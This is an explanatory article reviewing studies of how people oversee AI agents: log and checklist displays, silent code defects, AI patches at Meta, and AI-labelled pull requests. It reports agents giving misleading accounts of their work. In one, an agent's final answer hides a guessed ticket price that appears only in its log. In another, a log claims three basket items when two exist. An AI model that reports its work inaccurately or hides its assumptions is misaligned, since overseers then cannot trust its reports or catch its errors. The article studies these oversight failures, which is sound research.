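In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants asked an agent how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. In six of the twelve completed attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and used an estimate. The example below shows the same mistake with invented prices and wording.

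| Stage | What happens or appears |
|---|---|
| Action | The agent finds adult tickets at $40, free entry for the two-year-old and family passes at $250, but no price for the five-year-old. It uses $30. The real price is $25. |
| Log, step 9 of 14 | "Youth price not visible on this page. Continuing with an estimate of $30." |
| Summary of steps 6 to 10 | "Collected ticket and pass prices." |
| Final answer | "Annual passes will save your family $190." |

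The right answer is $170. The arithmetic behind $190 contains no errors, and the word "estimate" appears only in the log. In the real study, three of the six people noticed that the agent had guessed the price, but none of the three worked out the correct saving.

Reading the whole log doesn't always help, because the log can be wrong too. Another participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket in the browser held only two.

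### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Microsoft's Magentic-UI agent. Its standard screen lists the plan, every action and a short summary of each group of actions, next to screenshots of the browser.

In the opening study, people ran three tasks at once on this screen. The finished work was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list tuna recipes and ten of twelve attempts at the aquarium question. Participants found the log long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final answer. One noticed that the agent had strayed from the official website but decided to trust the agent anyway. Nobody used a different display, so these results can't show how many errors a better display would have prevented.

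The next study tried three shorter displays, which the researchers made by hand for tasks that the agent had already finished:

- The flowchart drew the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation display explained the answer in a paragraph, with underlined phrases that opened the matching screenshots.
- The specification display listed what had to be true for the answer to be right, with a tick for each requirement met, and then the assumptions the agent had made.

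The full log was always available as well. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages.

| Display | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when it was right | Average time | Average preference rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes | 2.75 |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes | 2.17 |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes | 2.08 |

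People did best with the specification display on both right and wrong answers, so it didn't just make them more suspicious. But each display had its own three tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, and the specification display may have had the easier ones. People who used it also took the longest and went back to the full log more often than the others did.

Participants' written reasons are more informative than these scores. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it can show that the agent followed a sensible plan, such as visiting the right website and then comparing prices, without showing that it misread a price. Participants liked the original log least overall, but those who also ranked the displays by how useful they were for checking an answer put the log first.

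### Faster and more confident, but no more errors caught

For the last study, the researchers combined the specification checklist with the full log. Clicking a requirement or an assumption scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot. Requirements had a green tick if the agent had met them, a yellow question mark if this was unknown and a red cross if the evidence contradicted them. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard log, and half of the answers were wrong.

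The paper reports the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of the individual values), with a small correction for small samples. For example, people who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 229.6 seconds with the new interface and 270.8 seconds with the log. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the 41-second difference is two-thirds of a standard deviation. After the correction, *g* is −0.65, which is negative because the new interface took less time. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

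| Measure | Standard log | New interface | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 232.9 seconds | 221.3 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when people found the error | 270.8 seconds | 229.6 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people missed the error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

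The small gain in accuracy with the new interface came entirely from people rejecting fewer right answers. According to counts worked out from the published averages, people caught the same number of errors with each interface, rejecting 13 of the 24 wrong answers. They also rejected two right answers with the log and none with the new interface. On the 11 wrong answers they accepted with each interface, they were more than a point more confident with the new one.

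Small studies like this one are better at showing how people make mistakes than at measuring how often they make them. With 24 wrong answers per interface, a single judgement changes the detection rate by four percentage points, and the results are compatible with a true improvement or decline of 20 points. The interval for the time saved on errors includes zero, and the interval for confidence only just excludes it. Both calculations treat the judgements as independent, although each person made several, so the real uncertainty may be greater.

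The checklist may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers filled it in from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as done got a green tick. In the aquarium example, "find the price of each ticket" could get a tick this way. People also tended to check the parts that were easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Participants could use a browser freely, and some redid the task themselves, which may have made the two interfaces look more alike than they would in everyday use.

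Zhang and colleagues found much the same pattern with a different design. Their tool opens live versions of the web pages that an agent's answer depends on, with the agent's search terms and filters in place and the relevant parts marked in red. In one example, an agent looked for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit, and the user could correct the location on the page itself. Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of which were wrong, and corrected any they thought needed it. They used the tool for four tasks and ordinary source links for the other four, with the log available throughout.

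| | Source links | Live evidence pages |
|---|---|---|
| Time, when the submitted answer was right | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Right answer submitted, agent right | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| Right answer submitted, agent wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The differences in time and confidence were significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. The seven-point gain on wrong answers amounts to two judgements out of 28. Some participants only checked that the agent had taken the expected actions. In a separate test, the software missed about 14% of the relevant pages, and a reviewer who looked only at the pages it selected would not see an error on a page it missed.

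Speed is easier to improve than error detection, and some studies measure only speed. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight participants took an average of 90 seconds to answer questions about agents' logs with the paper's interface, compared with 145 seconds with a standard dashboard. The questions tested whether participants could find information in the logs, not whether they noticed mistakes.

### Code that passes its tests

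Programmers can check an AI agent's code by running it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how people use this check. Thirty-six people who knew some Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, meaning it broke one of the requirements but passed the automatic tests. In the remaining two it failed the tests, and a comment explained the problem. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

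People easily dealt with the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high for missed defects as for fixed ones.

One task was to add up members' charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal the error. Entering a $50 charge and a $50 refund for the same member would reveal it, because the total would be $50 instead of zero. Dissanayake and colleagues tracked how far people got towards running such a test.

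| Stage reached | Number of the 71 silent defects |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a specific risk in the task | 40 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check, which makes 28.)

Almost everyone checked something, so measuring only whether people checked would not have revealed the problem. The largest share of missed defects came when people did only a general check, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In five cases, people had evidence of the defect on the screen but didn't understand it. Detection also depended heavily on the task. People fixed 75% of the refund defects, but only 8% of those in a task where the code wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable.

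People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so five more minutes of checking would not necessarily have caught the missed defects. Detection rose with Python skill, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, but not with experience with AI agents.

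After three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had been right. They then fixed 51% of silent defects in the second half, up from 28% in the first. They did not check more often, but their checks were better aimed. Because every participant got this feedback, the improvement may have come from the feedback or just from practice. People also seemed more alert after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second result comes from only six people.

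Dissanayake and colleagues varied how visible the error was and kept the interface the same. Their results therefore show how much reviewers depend on an outside signal, but not which display would provide one. The signal was also unusually helpful because the comment identified the problem. A failed test with no explanation might help reviewers less.

### AI patches in code review at Meta

Most companies have a second programmer review a change before it goes into use. At Meta, reviewers comment on a colleague's code and the colleague revises it. Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, describe a tool that turns a reviewer's comment into a patch, a ready-made edit that the colleague can accept or ignore. They ran two randomized trials in late 2024, each comparing reviews with and without AI patches. In the October trial, reviewers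 saw the patches in full. In the trial that began in late November, the patches were collapsed on the reviewer's screen until the reviewer clicked to open them.

| Change compared with no AI patches | Patches shown to reviewers | Patches collapsed for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Time the code spent in review | +5.5% | +0.4% |
| Time reviewers spent looking at it | +6.7% | +1.2% |
| Total time from submission to decision | +3.0% | +0.3% |

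In the October trial, the increases in the top two rows were significant. None of the increases was significant when the patches were collapsed. (The paper's text gives 5.5% for viewing time as well, but its table gives 6.7%.) Reviewers said they felt they had to check any patch on the screen before approving the code. The two displays ran in separate trials, so there is no direct comparison, but hiding the patches most likely removed the slowdown.

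Neither trial measured defects, so the extra time may have been wasted or reviewers may have spent it catching bad patches. Code authors applied a similar share of patches in both trials, about 11% of those that the tool could have offered in response to comments. This suggests that the reviewers' scrutiny didn't change how many patches were applied, but it may have changed which ones were applied and how good they were. The tool normally showed a patch only after it had passed automatic tests, which don't catch silent defects. Collapsing the patches left the checking to the code authors, and the trials don't show how carefully they did it.

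### How people review AI-written code

On sites such as GitHub, a proposed change to a program is called a pull request. A growing number of pull requests come from AI agents, and some projects require authors to disclose this. Labeling a pull request as AI-generated is a small change in presentation, and researchers have tested whether it makes reviewers more careful.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed four pieces of code, each with a note giving the author's rank and stating whether the author had used AI. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, or on the number of comments. Rank did affect the ratings, and engineers judged the same code to be worse when it seemed to come from a junior colleague. Nearly all the engineers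 used AI to write code, so people less used to it might react differently. Some may also have overlooked the label. Three of the four pieces contained planted bugs, but the paper doesn't report how many the engineers found.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, parts of which were falsely labelled as AI-generated. Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% where it was complex, but the pattern of their eye movements gave no sign that they read it more closely. The label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used that prompt in their review, so the longer times may reflect the extra information as well as suspicion. The researchers planted faults in the code but did not record whether anyone caught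 them.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Singh and colleagues measured whether 385 developers accepted incorrect code revisions. Labelling a revision as human or AI had no statistically supported effect on whether developers accepted it. They accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

Reviewers describe themselves as stricter than these experiments suggest. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% said they needed more evidence before approving an AI-written change than a human-written one. When doubts remained, 44% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one. These figures are self-reported. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), another questionnaire study, lists test logs and records of why a change was made among the kinds of evidence whose effect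 on reviewers still needs testing.

In an observational study, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on GitHub. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and only 16% had visible human participation. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, the share with visible human participation was almost the same for agents (30%) and people (31%), so the low overall figures aren't evidence that reviewers neglect AI-written code in particular.

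Such records can't show whether a review caught anything, and they leave out anyone who read the code and approved it without commenting. They can also make human review look more common than it is. In the projects with both kinds of author, about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed test. Duma and colleagues count these instructions as human participation, although a person can write one without reading the code.
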